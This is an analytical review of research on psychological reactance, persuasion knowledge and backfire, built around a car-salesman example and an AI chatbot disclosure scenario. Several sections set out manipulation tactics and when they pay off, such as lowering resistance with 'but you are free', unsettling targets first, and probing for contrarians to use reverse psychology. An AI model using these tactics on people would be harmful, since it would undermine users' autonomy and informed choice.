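# Psychological reactance and backfire when people detect persuasion attempts

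## What reactance and persuasion knowledge are, and how they might protect a target

Psychological reactance is a person's motivation to restore a freedom they feel someone is threatening or has taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966, and researchers still commonly use it to explain why an appeal has the opposite of its intended effect. Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about how, when and why others try to influence them, and about how to respond. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term in 1994 and built a model around it. Most research on both ideas concerns advertising, selling and health campaigns, but the ideas also apply to manipulation more generally. A manipulator who has to experiment on a person to learn what works on them may reveal the attempt in the process. The person might then resist, or even move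 in the opposite direction, and the manipulator might end up worse off than if they had never experimented.

Suppose a customer is looking at a used car. The salesman makes small talk, asking what she drives now, whether she has children, and what she liked about her last car. Then he asks what monthly payment would feel comfortable, writes the figure down, and asks whether she would drive the car home today if he could get his manager to agree to it. Around this point, his questions begin to feel like a technique.

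The customer is the target. The salesman is probing, which means acting on or questioning a target to learn what will influence them. If he sees that talk of safety bores her and switches to resale value, he is also an adaptive manipulator, meaning a persuader, human or machine, that changes its approach to one person according to how that person responds. The term sounds harsh, but the definition also covers an honest salesman who listens well. Noticing means she recognizes for herself, during the conversation or after it, that he is trying to steer her.

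Suppose she would have raised her offer by $500 if she hadn't noticed the persuasion attempt, but she noticed it and raises the offer by only $200. Resistance is this $300 reduction in her movement toward the persuader's position. If she lowers her offer instead, that is backfire, or the boomerang effect, which is movement away from the persuader's position. Backfire is easy to see, at least in principle, but resistance is harder because nobody ever observes what she would have done if she had noticed nothing.

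The customer receives a forewarning if a friend explains beforehand that the salesman will ask about monthly payments, and why. The salesman uses concealment when he chooses a milder or less obvious approach so that she doesn't notice the persuasion, such as switching to small talk when he sees her stiffen. If the dealer replaces him with a chatbot, identity disclosure is a label saying that customers are dealing with an AI system, and intent disclosure is a statement of what the dealer has instructed the chatbot to make them believe or do. In learning theory, regret is the reward a learner loses compared with one who knew the relevant facts from the start. Here it would be the money the salesman forgoes while he learns what a colleague who already knew this customer could have told him.

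### Brehm's four steps

In Brehm's theory, a person has a freedom, a threat to that freedom causes reactance, and reactance leads the person to try to restore the freedom. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) and *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues, 2026) both review the theory in that order.

For Brehm, a freedom is a belief about how one may act, and it can cover feelings and attitudes as well as behaviour. Reactance can occur only if the person knows that the freedom exists and feels able to use it, because otherwise there is nothing to threaten. The customer's belief that she can walk out matters more than whether she legally can. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) adds the freedom not to commit to any position. The salesman's question about driving home today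 threatens this freedom.

A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise. Brehm distinguished it from elimination, which removes the freedom altogether, as an outright ban does. Persuasion is nearly always a threat rather than an elimination, and some researchers hold that every persuasive attempt threatens freedom to some extent. A threat need not be hostile. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of feeling pressured to return a favour, so offering customers free coffee in a showroom should carry a slight risk of provoking reactance.

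Brehm expected the resulting reactance to be stronger when the freedom is more important to the person, when the threat is more severe, when a larger share of the person's freedoms is threatened at once, and when the freedom is the only one that can satisfy a given need. The evidence for these predictions is uneven. Experiments support the effect of severity, usually by comparing a message full of "must" and "should" with one that says "perhaps" and "maybe". Rosenberg and colleagues found one study from 1970 that supports the prediction about the share of freedoms, one from 1975 that does not, and little since. They also list perceived intent to persuade among the things that strengthen reactance. This factor matters most for the customer's case, because the salesman's questions may threaten her more once she sees what they are for.

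Restoration, the last step, can be direct or indirect. Direct restoration means doing the discouraged thing or refusing the encouraged one. Rosenberg and colleagues cite American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them underage. In indirect restoration, people may come to like the threatened option more, watch someone else exercise the freedom, exercise a related freedom themselves, or think worse of whoever made the threat. Reynolds-Tylus also includes denying that any threat exists.

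Reactance does not always protect a target. A customer who buys a car under pressure and then tells everyone she knows to avoid the dealer has restored her freedom, but the dealer still made the sale, and an experimenter who recorded only the purchase would see no resistance. A customer who tells herself that nobody is pushing her has also dealt with the discomfort, but she is as vulnerable to persuasion as before. When people repeatedly fail to restore their freedom, they may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead, which Rosenberg and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. A persistent enough persuader might profit from this.

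The strength of reactance also depends on the listener. Reynolds-Tylus reports that people high in trait reactance, a lasting tendency to perceive threats to freedom, see more threat in messages and resist them more. Some psychologists doubt that this is a real personality trait, since the questionnaires explain little and may only measure mood. Momentary states matter too. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. People who felt uncertain reacted to a controlling message much as they did to a supportive one. If that result holds generally, reactance is weakest in people who already feel uncertain, and manipulators would presumably want to target them.

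### Anger and negative thoughts

Brehm did not think anyone could measure reactance directly. In 1981, he and Sharon Brehm still described it as a hypothetical variable inferred from people's behavior. This made the theory circular, because researchers cited reactance as the cause whenever an appeal failed or boomeranged, and their evidence for reactance was that same outcome.

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested what reactance consists of. According to Reynolds-Tylus, they collected four ideas of what it might be: counterarguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects on persuasion, or both so closely mixed that their effects can't be separated, which they called the intertwined model. They ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, in which some people read a message that strongly threatened their freedom and others read one that threatened it weakly.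 Then they checked which idea best fitted the statistical path from threat to attitude. The intertwined model fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, which pooled 20 studies and 4,942 people, also found that the intertwined model fitted best.

To measure anger, researchers ask people to rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them. To measure negative thoughts, they ask people to write down whatever went through their minds as they read. Research assistants then split the text into single thoughts, remove those that are irrelevant or only express feelings, and count those that oppose the message. This is slow, and some thoughts are hard to classify. For example, "Is this claim true?" could express hostility or just curiosity. Many later studies therefore let participants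 code their own thoughts, or replace the listing with a few rating questions, though Reynolds-Tylus notes that nobody had systematically checked whether these shortcuts are as valid.

Anger and negative thoughts alone do not establish reactance, because a message can irritate people for other reasons, such as spelling mistakes. Researchers who want to stay close to Brehm therefore also measure whether people felt their freedom was threatened, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", and test whether the anger and negative thoughts follow from that threat. A study that skips this step may have measured irritation that had nothing to do with a threat to freedom.

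### Friestad and Wright's model

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, the target brings three kinds of knowledge to an encounter. A car customer, for example, knows something about cars (topic knowledge), about the salesman and his dealership (agent knowledge), and about how selling works (persuasion knowledge). *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* breaks persuasion knowledge down further into beliefs about marketers' goals, their tactics, whether those tactics are effective and fair, and one's own goals and ways of coping. The salesman also has his own knowledge, including knowledge of the customer, and he adds to it by probing.

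People acquire persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, partly by persuading others. A customer who has sold her own car, for example, knows why someone might ask her to name a figure early. Friestad and Wright observed that people move quickly between the roles of target and agent, and Reilly (2013) uses this observation in *Resistance Is Not Futile* to argue that law students should learn persuasion tactics for defence as well as attack.

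Friestad and Wright called the central mechanism the change of meaning. When a person recognises an action as a tactic, they reinterpret what it is for. A car buyer might first take a salesman's question about monthly payments as help with staying within her budget, then see it as a way of steering the talk from the price of the car to the size of an instalment. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives another example, a restaurant whose listing omits its hygiene grade. A reader without the relevant persuasion knowledge takes this for an oversight, while a reader with it suspects that the restaurant has something to hide. In the paper's experiments, people drew the suspicious inference more readily when they got the information through a conversation than from a table on a screen, which might count against a persuader who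 works by talking.

Questions are a particularly good test of the change of meaning because they do not look like persuasion. Psychologists have known since 1980 that asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it. In an early demonstration, Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would volunteer three hours to the American Cancer Society. When they were later asked to volunteer, 31 per cent agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had not been asked for a prediction. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, suspected that such questions work because people do not recognise them as attempts at influence.

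Marketing students answered a question about either how likely they were to floss their teeth in the coming week or how likely they were to eat fatty food. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a sponsor's name beneath it. The sponsor was either fairly neutral, such as the American Dental Association, or had an obvious stake in the answer, such as an invented association of dental products manufacturers. A separate group of 69 students rated, from 1 to 7, how much each version seemed intended to persuade them. The plain question scored 2.43, the version with the neutral sponsor 3.20, and the version with the self-interested sponsor 5.89. A week later, the students in the main experiment reported what they had done.

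| Version of the question | Times flossed in the week | Times ate fatty food in the week |
|---|---|---|
| No question on this behaviour | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question alone | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a neutral sponsor | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from a self-interested sponsor | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The plain question pushed both behaviours in the socially approved direction. Naming the self-interested sponsor led to resistance on fatty food, removing most of the question's effect and leaving a difference from the control group that could be due to chance. On flossing, it led to backfire, with students who thought about the dental products manufacturers reporting far less flossing than students who had not been asked the question.

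The result deserves some suspicion. It rests on self-reports from 205 students, split across six versions of the question, and it is hard to believe that one line of small print really reduced flossing from about once a day to once every four days. Some students may simply have reported less flossing because they were annoyed with the people asking. The experiment is still an unusually clean illustration of the mechanism, because the question's apparent purpose changed while its wording stayed the same.

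Students saw somewhat more persuasive intent in the neutral sponsor's question than in the plain one, but the question still worked, with no reliable loss of effect. This fits Friestad and Wright's account of coping, which means responding in a way that serves one's own goals. People often leave out this part of the model when they summarise it as a theory of scepticism. According to *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, the model's targets try to hold valid attitudes toward what is on offer. Sometimes that means accepting that the persuader has a point. Gurney and colleagues describe openness as the natural response when a business seems to be helping a person toward their own goals, and scepticism as the response when it seems to put its own goals first. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed in four studies that drawing on persuasion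 knowledge can make a persuader more credible. When the tactic was itself credible, people who thought about it as a tactic came away with a better opinion of the seller and the product. For example, a customer may recognise that a salesman is using a tactic when he invites her to bring her own mechanic, and still be right to trust him more for it.

Later researchers have split persuasion knowledge into two kinds to account for this. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* separates conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is recognizing intent and tactics, from evaluative persuasion knowledge, which is the critical or emotional response. Noticing, as defined above, is only the conceptual kind.

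### Where the two theories part

Reactance requires a felt threat to freedom, whereas persuasion knowledge requires only recognizing a persuasion attempt. A customer can feel pressured without realizing that the salesman is following a script, or she can recognize the script and like it. Fransen and colleagues accordingly treat threats to freedom and concerns about deception as separate motives for resisting persuasion, along with a third, reluctance to change. They propose that concern about deception leads people mainly to contest the message by arguing with its content, discrediting its source or objecting to its tactics. Any of the three motives can lead to avoidance, and their examples include shoppers who cross the street to escape a salesperson. They also note that a message can fail for reasons unrelated to a motive to resist, such as its poor quality.

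Persuasion knowledge and reactance often occur together. According to *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge*, people who become aware of a sponsor's persuasive intent feel less free to think what they want. This threat produces reactance, and they discount the claims to regain their freedom. This is probably the most common way that noticing persuasion leads to resistance, but people can recognize an attempt without feeling threatened, as the customer who trusts the salesman with the mechanic does.

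The difference also changes what a manipulator has to hide. A salesman can reduce the threat by saying "perhaps" instead of "must", but the customer may still recognise his questions as a technique. Burying the question about payments in a chat about household budgets makes the technique harder to recognise, but she will still feel pressure when he asks her to sign today. Much of the laboratory work on reactance uses openly controlling language, which a careful prober would avoid, so its results do not necessarily apply to quiet probing.

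Recognition also has a weakness, because using it takes effort. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues found that students corrected for a question's influence only when they had enough spare mental capacity. Fransen and colleagues mention later research in which people applied persuasion knowledge automatically, so the effort may shrink with practice. Still, a customer is probably easier to influence in her third hour at the dealership than in her first.

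### The protective argument

Anyone who hopes that noticing protects people from manipulation can put the hope as an argument with four premises:

1. To influence a particular person well, a manipulator must probe that person.
2. The person notices the probing.
3. Noticing produces resistance.
4. The resistance costs the manipulator more than the probing gains.

If all four premises hold, manipulation by trial and error defeats itself, and a manipulator who understood this would not try it. Reilly quotes a negotiation expert's saying that "a tactic perceived is no tactic", which combines the last two premises but is too strong. In the flossing experiment, the neutral sponsor's question still worked even though students saw a little more purpose in it, and Isaac and Grayson's credible tactics worked better because people noticed them. The other premises are also doubtful. A manipulator may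 not need to probe if one good message works on nearly everybody, or if they can buy the information elsewhere. People also often ask each other questions like what their last car was, so such a probe may not stand out.

None of these premises is simply true or false. Each holds to some degree, and what matters is how the degrees combine. A small piece of accounting does the combining. Let p be the chance that the target notices. Then:

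average effect = (1 − p) × effect when unnoticed + p × effect when noticed

"Effect" means movement toward the persuader's position, so backfire counts as a negative number. The formula is true by arithmetic, whatever the psychology, as long as the two effects are averages over the people who did not notice and the people who did. Rearranged, it shows that the average effect equals the effect when unnoticed, minus p times the gap between the two effects. Noticing therefore does the manipulator little harm if it is rare or if the gap is small.

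The flossing experiment gives a rough estimate of how likely noticing must be before a persuasion attempt backfires on average, if we treat the plain question as the unnoticed attempt and the self-interested sponsor's question as the noticed one. This is crude, since the sponsor's name also changes who is asking. The unnoticed question adds 3.59 flossings a week and the noticed one subtracts 4.66, so the average effect falls to zero when the probability of noticing, p, reaches 3.59 ÷ 8.25, or about 44 per cent. Above that, the manufacturers would do better not to ask. For fatty food, tested on students from the same classes, the unnoticed question removes 2.38 helpings a week and the noticed one still removes 0.59. If one takes that last figure at face value, the question reduces consumption on average even if everyone notices.

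When a manipulator has an alternative to probing, the effect of probing should be compared with the effect of that alternative rather than with zero. The salesman, for example, could skip the probing and give everybody the same pitch. Suppose this standard pitch moves customers 4 points on some scale of willingness to buy, while a pitch adapted through probing moves them 6 points if they notice nothing and 1 point if they notice. Nothing backfires here, since even customers who notice become more willing to buy. Yet probing beats the standard pitch only while p is below 40 per cent, because the possible gain is 2 points and the gap between unnoticed and noticed is 5. If adaptation adds only half a point, making the unnoticed figure 4.5, the limit falls to about 14 per cent. The risk of being noticed that a manipulator can accept therefore depends heavily on how much there is to gain from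 knowing the individual, as well as on how badly people take being manipulated.

People who notice may have been more sceptical from the start, or less interested in the car, than people who do not. In that case, the gap between the two groups overstates the effect of noticing, and a warning that made everybody notice would lower the average effect by less than the formula suggests. The quantities in the formula also change together. A salesman who conceals his probing lowers p, but he may learn less about the customer from a milder question, and the adapted pitch then gains less too.

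Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the calculation. Laboratory studies that compare pushy messages with mild ones, and meta-analyses of those studies, test whether a felt threat produces resistance and how often it leads to backfire. Experiments with forewarnings or disclosures also test whether noticing leads to resistance, but they reveal very little about p because the experimenter alerts the target. Experiments in which people must notice for themselves are needed to estimate p and test the premise that targets can detect probing. Experiments that compare adapted messages with standard ones measure how much knowledge of the individual helps, and so test whether a manipulator needs to probe at all. The claim that manipulators lose more by probing than they gain is the hardest to test, because it requires every quantity at once. Researchers can use mathematical models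 of a learner whose target may walk away to calculate when the loss exceeds the gain, given assumptions about the other quantities. Observing persuasion in real use can show whether people whose living depends on the answer keep probing, although a sales technique may survive because of the customers who never noticed it.

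## How strong the resistance is in laboratory studies, and how often it becomes reversal

Psychologists have tested the link between felt threat and resistance mostly by varying the tone of health advice. In a typical reactance experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read the same advice in either forceful or mild wording. The forceful version might say "You must get a flu vaccine this autumn, and there is no excuse for putting it off", and the mild one "You could consider getting a flu vaccine this autumn". Participants then report how threatened their freedom felt, how angry they were, what they thought as they read, and whether they intend to follow the advice.

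### What a typical experiment can show

Because readers are randomly assigned to a forceful or mild message, a difference in anger between the two groups comes from the wording or from chance. But anger isn't randomly assigned, so angry readers may refuse the vaccine simply because people who already disliked vaccines got angrier. The experiment also can't show whether the forceful message did any harm unless a third group reads no message. Both messages may have made people more favorable to vaccination, with the mild one doing slightly better.

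The questionnaires also fail to separate some concepts that the theory distinguishes. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured the threat to freedom with four statements from Dillard and Shen's 2005 study, including "The message tried to manipulate me." Someone who agrees with that has noticed a persuasion attempt, whether or not they feel any less free, so the scale partly measures whether people detect persuasion. For negative thoughts, participants reported whether their thoughts during the video were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. This comes close to asking whether they liked the video, and people who dislike a video seldom find it convincing. Some of the link between reactance and failed persuasion may therefore come from overlap between the questions used to measure them.

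An experiment on organ donation shows how little the wording can do. The researchers behind *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* gave 1,350 people messages about opt-out donation, a system in which everyone counts as a donor unless they refuse. They varied the tone, and also whether the message described what people would gain from the recommended choice or lose by rejecting it. These were the average scores in the four groups:

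| Measure | Mild, gains | Forceful, gains | Mild, losses | Forceful, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.03 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Anger | 1.81 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Counter-arguing | 2.44 | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.52 |
| Credibility of the message | 5.71 | 5.57 | 5.60 | 5.48 |

Forceful wording made people feel less free by 0.22 points in one pair of groups and 0.13 in the other. These differences are small, since individual scores varied by about 1.3 points around the average. Anger and counter-arguing hardly changed, so in Brehm's terms the wording produced a small threat to freedom and almost no reactance.

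### The two links, and what they multiply to

A single experiment may fail because of its topic or participants, so researchers average the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies from 28 articles published between 2005 and 2024. They report effects as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Compared with mild wording, forceful wording increased anger (r = .21), negative thoughts (r = .17) and reactance (r = .20). The reactance figure is based on 53 effect sizes, exactly the sum of the 28 for anger and the 25 for negative thoughts, so it looks like an average of those two results and shouldn't count as a third piece of evidence.

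Li and Shi found that messages about gains and losses aroused about the same amount of reactance (r = −.02), although this comparison rests on only 12 effect sizes. According to *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University news item on their work, people reacted more strongly to forceful wording in plain text than in richer formats such as video. They also reacted more strongly to it when the advice concerned a repeated habit, perhaps because people guard the freedoms they use every day.

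For the second link, from reactance to persuasion, Li and Shi found correlations of −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts, so people who were angrier or more critical tended to be less persuaded. The −.23 applies only to anger, though popular summaries sometimes quote it as the figure for reactance as a whole.

Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses through each reaction:

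- Through anger: .21 × −.23 = −.048
- Through negative thoughts: .17 × −.18 = −.031

These effects are tiny. Their sum is about −.08, but it counts some of the same resistance twice because angry people also tend to have negative thoughts. A fair estimate for both routes together is between −.05 and −.08.

The multiplication assumes that anger and negative thoughts cause the loss of persuasion. If they only indicate that people disagreed from the start, the true indirect effect is even smaller. But imprecise questionnaires usually make correlations look weaker than they are, so the true effect could also be larger. The product covers only the effect that passes through reactance. Forceful wording might also help a message by making it clearer, or hurt it by making it less credible, as in the organ donation experiment.

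*Pushing Reactance Theory* reports a 2025 experiment with 955 people that gives some support to the usual account, in which a felt threat leads to reactance and reactance then affects the outcome. This sequence fitted the data better than rival explanations did. The setting was unusual because the participants were being asked for advice. Even indirect requests could provoke reactance. Participants felt more threatened by an indirect request when they thought the asker could have controlled the problem, and the resulting reactance made their advice worse.

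In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and likewise found the expected chain from threatening language to perceived threat, reactance and weaker persuasion. The results varied considerably between studies, partly with the age, gender and type of participants. Petrova describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak in her news report on that work, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (2026). She also reports that messages with more threatening features, such as exclamation marks and phrases like "have to", did not arouse more reactance than messages with fewer.

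### What a correlation of .20 means for one person

If the correlation between wording and reactance is .20, wording accounts for 4 per cent of the differences in reactance between people (.20 squared).

Suppose we randomly pair readers of the forceful message with readers of the mild one. If wording made no difference, the forceful message's reader would show more reactance in 50 of 100 pairs. With an r of .20, that happens in about 61. For the indirect effect on persuasion, with an r of −.05, the mild message's reader would be more persuaded in about 53 of 100 pairs. These differences are too small for anyone to reliably tell from one person's response which message they had read.

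These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, but anger scores often don't. In *Don’t touch that dial*, an experiment on messages about changes to a smart thermostat's settings, most participants felt little anger whichever message they saw, and a few felt much more. An average effect of .20 may therefore come from a minority who get angry while the rest barely react. This matters to a salesman because a furious customer is more likely than a slightly irritated one to complain to the manager or warn other buyers.

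By the standards of the field, .20 is modest but respectable. Eisend, Pol and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Have We Learned About Consumer Research?*, combined 222 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .28, which explains 7.8 per cent of the variance. The effect on persuasion is best compared with the effects of other choices that a persuader makes about a message, which are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, for example whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The typical choice made a difference of about r = .10.

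O'Keefe and Hoeken also used prediction intervals, which estimate the range in which the result of a new study is likely to fall. A confidence interval only shows how precisely researchers know the average. The prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, so the form of message that works better on average will sometimes work worse. Specifying the conditions more closely didn't eliminate this uncertainty. If tone behaves like these other choices, a persuader who drops every "must" will usually gain a little, but can't count on a gain in any particular conversation.

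### What happens when a label reveals the persuasion

Sponsored content is advertising inside something that looks like ordinary media, such as a brand in a television programme or a paid mention on a blog. Experiments on it compare people who see the same advertisement with and without a label that reveals what it is, so they test the effect of noticing persuasion more directly than experiments on tone, which vary how forceful a message is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 separate sets of data from 61 papers.

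| Outcome | Effect of the label (r) |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | .26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | .26 |
| Scepticism, feeling deceived and critical reading | .11 |
| Credibility | −.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise support the brand | −.02 |

Eisend and colleagues call the third row resistance, but it measures reactions to the advertisement. Brand attitude and purchase intention are closer to resistance in the sense of reduced movement toward the persuader's position. Labels made people think somewhat worse of the brand but had no reliable effect on whether they meant to buy it (−.02).

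The averages include people who overlooked the label, so they probably understate its effect on people who take it in. Eisend and colleagues also estimated that understanding that the content was meant to persuade had a sizeable negative effect on attitude to the brand (−.33), whereas merely recognising it as advertising had almost none (−.02). Recognition did help people remember the brand. These estimates come from correlations between people's answers, so they are less secure than the effects of the labels. Still, they suggest that people recognising an advertisement is much less of a problem for the persuader than people thinking about its attempt to change their minds.

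People seem to react most negatively when they discover a persuasion attempt late. When the label appeared after the content, its effect on attitude to the brand was −.35, compared with −.05 for labels at other times, and its effect on credibility was −.42, compared with −.01. The two figures for late labels are based on only 17 and 15 effect sizes, so their exact size is uncertain. The direction makes sense, because people who learn afterwards that someone was selling to them have to revise an opinion they have already formed. Similarly, people may react more strongly to a manipulator if they notice the manipulation after a conversation than if they notice it during one.

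Labels hardly helped children and adolescents recognise advertising (an effect of .02, compared with .30 for adults), and didn't lower their opinion of the brand. Over the years the studies cover, labels did less and less damage to brands, while their effect on persuasion knowledge stayed stable. Consumers may have got used to paid content and stopped minding it. If so, people can notice persuasion as often as before but resist it less.

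Publication bias could inflate all these numbers, because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Eisend and colleagues checked for it by calculating how many unpublished studies with no effect would make each result unreliable. For attitude to the brand, the answer was 2,400, far above the customary threshold of 455. The resistance score only just passed, with 218 against a threshold of 170. Many statisticians consider this a weak test, because it assumes that the missing studies average zero effect, when some may have found the opposite effect.

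*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) reviewed more than 25 years of research and found that persuasion knowledge usually leads people to cope more actively and to judge marketers less favourably. The findings varied considerably, as they do for reactance. Isaac and Grayson showed that recognising a credible tactic can raise a person's opinion of the seller, which may explain some of this variation.

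In a later paper, *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) combined 162 sets of data and compared people's persuasion knowledge with advertising spending. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending up to a certain level and fell as spending increased further. This suggests that some exposure to persuasion trains people to spot it and that very heavy exposure may make them worse at spotting it. The result concerns how people acquire persuasion knowledge and doesn't show how much that knowledge helps them resist. Since the analysis compares studies from different settings, other differences between those settings could also produce this pattern.

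### Resistance without reversal

Li and Shi's correlations show that forceful messages arouse more reactance than mild ones and that people who feel more reactance are less persuaded. Both findings would also be true if every message in every study had persuaded people a little, so they don't show that forceful messages backfire. Writers on reactance often treat resistance and backfire as the same thing. Hong Kong Baptist University, for example, claims in a news item that forceful language drives audiences to do "the exact opposite" of what the message requests.

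An experimenter can show backfire only by comparing people who got the message with people who got none, or by measuring the same people before and after. Many studies do neither. *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination*, for example, assigned 648 American adults to either a threatening or a non-threatening message and surveyed them only afterwards. This design can show that one message does worse than the other, but not that either turned anyone against the vaccine. The flossing experiment by Williams and colleagues included a group that was not questioned, which is why its result counts as backfire.

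The best-known evidence for backfire comes from political science. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read mock news articles containing a misleading claim by a politician, some with a correction added. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that the weapons had existed than those who did not. This became known as the backfire effect, and many journalists concluded that facts only entrench people who disagree with them. But when Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq correction again in a second study, it reduced the false belief among conservatives as a whole.

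Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people, testing corrections on 52 polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely. No correction reliably produced it. People generally moved toward the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments using arguments and evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no backlash among people who had begun on the other side. In 2021, Nyhan himself wrote that researchers and the press had exaggerated the effect. He argued that corrections usually do some good, but that the improvement often fades.

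These studies deal with corrections and political evidence, and most of them don't order people about or hide their purpose, so they don't test reactance directly. Research on climate messages addresses both reactance and backfire. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) examines messages telling people that scientists agree on the human causes of climate change. Its meta-analysis found no evidence of backfire, even though such messages may arouse reactance in conservatives, so people can apparently resent a message without turning against its conclusion.

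Messages like these therefore rarely backfire on average, though some individuals may still reverse. If 80 people out of 100 move one point toward the persuader and 20 move one point away, the average still moves 0.6 points toward the persuader. Researchers can find the 20 only if they share some recorded characteristic, such as party or age, because nobody can observe how the same person would have responded without the message. Backfire like that in the flossing experiment may also be real but occur only under narrow conditions, such as when the source is obviously self-interested.

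This matters for the protective argument, which would be easy to win if persuasion had a strongly negative effect on people who noticed it. In the earlier example, noticing cut the effect of the salesman's adapted pitch from 6 points to 1, so probing beat the 4-point standard pitch only if fewer than 40 per cent of customers noticed. If noticing cut the effect only to 5, probing would beat the standard pitch even if every customer noticed. The laboratory results make a small reduction like this more plausible than a reversal. But they don't show how people react when they catch someone experimenting on them, which may well offend them more than a pushy leaflet about vaccines.

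### "But you are free"

A persuader who expects reactance can try to lower it by reminding the target that they may refuse. For example, someone asks a stranger for change for the bus and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". Psychologists call this the "but you are free" technique. People already know they can refuse, but saying so acknowledges the freedom that the request threatens.

Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, combined 52 studies with 28,759 participants and found an effect of g = 0.44 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51). The statistic g measures the difference between two groups relative to the usual spread between people. If 30 per cent of people agree to a plain request, an effect of this size would raise agreement to about 49 per cent, based on the standard conversion for yes-or-no outcomes.

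The true effect is probably smaller. Fillon and colleagues warn that most recent studies had too few participants to reliably detect such an effect, and that publication bias may have inflated the average. Publication bias inflates an average more when studies are small, because a small study usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated its result. Fillon and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a method that favored a particular result but couldn't correct flaws in the studies they analyzed. They also note that recent research has questioned the theory behind the technique.

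The effect is also surprisingly large if the phrase works by removing reactance. Expressed as a correlation, 0.44 is about .21, several times the size of the −.05 to −.08 effect that forceful wording seems to have through anger and negative thoughts. One explanation is that the published effect is too big. Another is that the phrase works in other ways, such as by making the asker seem polite or by making a refusal feel like the target's own mean decision. A third is that reactance matters more in a live encounter than in a written message on a screen. Fillon and colleagues found a stronger effect face to face, which fits the second and third explanations equally well.

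Whatever the reason it works, the technique is a problem for people who rely on noticing persuasion to protect themselves. A salesman can easily say "it's entirely up to you" after every suggestion. The customer may still see that he is selling, but she has less reason to feel pushed, so the phrase can reduce her resistance without reducing her awareness. It need not be deceptive, because she really is free to leave and an honest salesman would want her to know it.

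*The Uncertainty-Dissuasion Model of Reactance Inhibition* (2024) proposes making people doubt their existing attitude before the message arrives, so that they feel less need to defend it. During the message, the persuader would try to influence the judgements that make people angry and how much they trust their own thoughts. The paper gives examples of techniques for each. These proposals fit Rosenberg and Siegel's finding that people who already felt uncertain showed little extra reactance to a controlling message. A manipulator could use the same method by unsettling a person before asking for something.

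### Reverse psychology

Someone using reverse psychology recommends the opposite of what they want, hoping that reactance will make the target rebel. A salesman might say "This model is probably more car than you need", expecting the customer to insist on it.

Reverse psychology works only if the message backfires. If the customer merely discounts the salesman's remark, she still moves a little toward the cheaper car, which is the opposite of what he wants. Since messages seldom reverse opinion on average, the tactic should usually fail when someone uses it on everybody. It should also fail if the customer sees through it, because she can then work out what the salesman wants and resist that instead.

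A reversed pitch could still work if the persuader has correctly identified a contrarian. Suppose an ordinary pitch moves nine customers in ten 2 points toward the expensive car and the tenth 3 points away from it, and a reversed pitch has the opposite effects. If the salesman uses the same pitch on everybody, the ordinary one gains an average of 1.5 points and the reversed one loses 1.5. The reversed pitch is the better choice only when he is more than 40 per cent sure that the customer is a contrarian. To get from 10 per cent to that level, he has to learn something about her, perhaps by making a harmless suggestion and seeing whether she resists. Backfire would then give him another reason to probe, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what others tell her is easy to steer once he knows this.

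### What the experiments leave out

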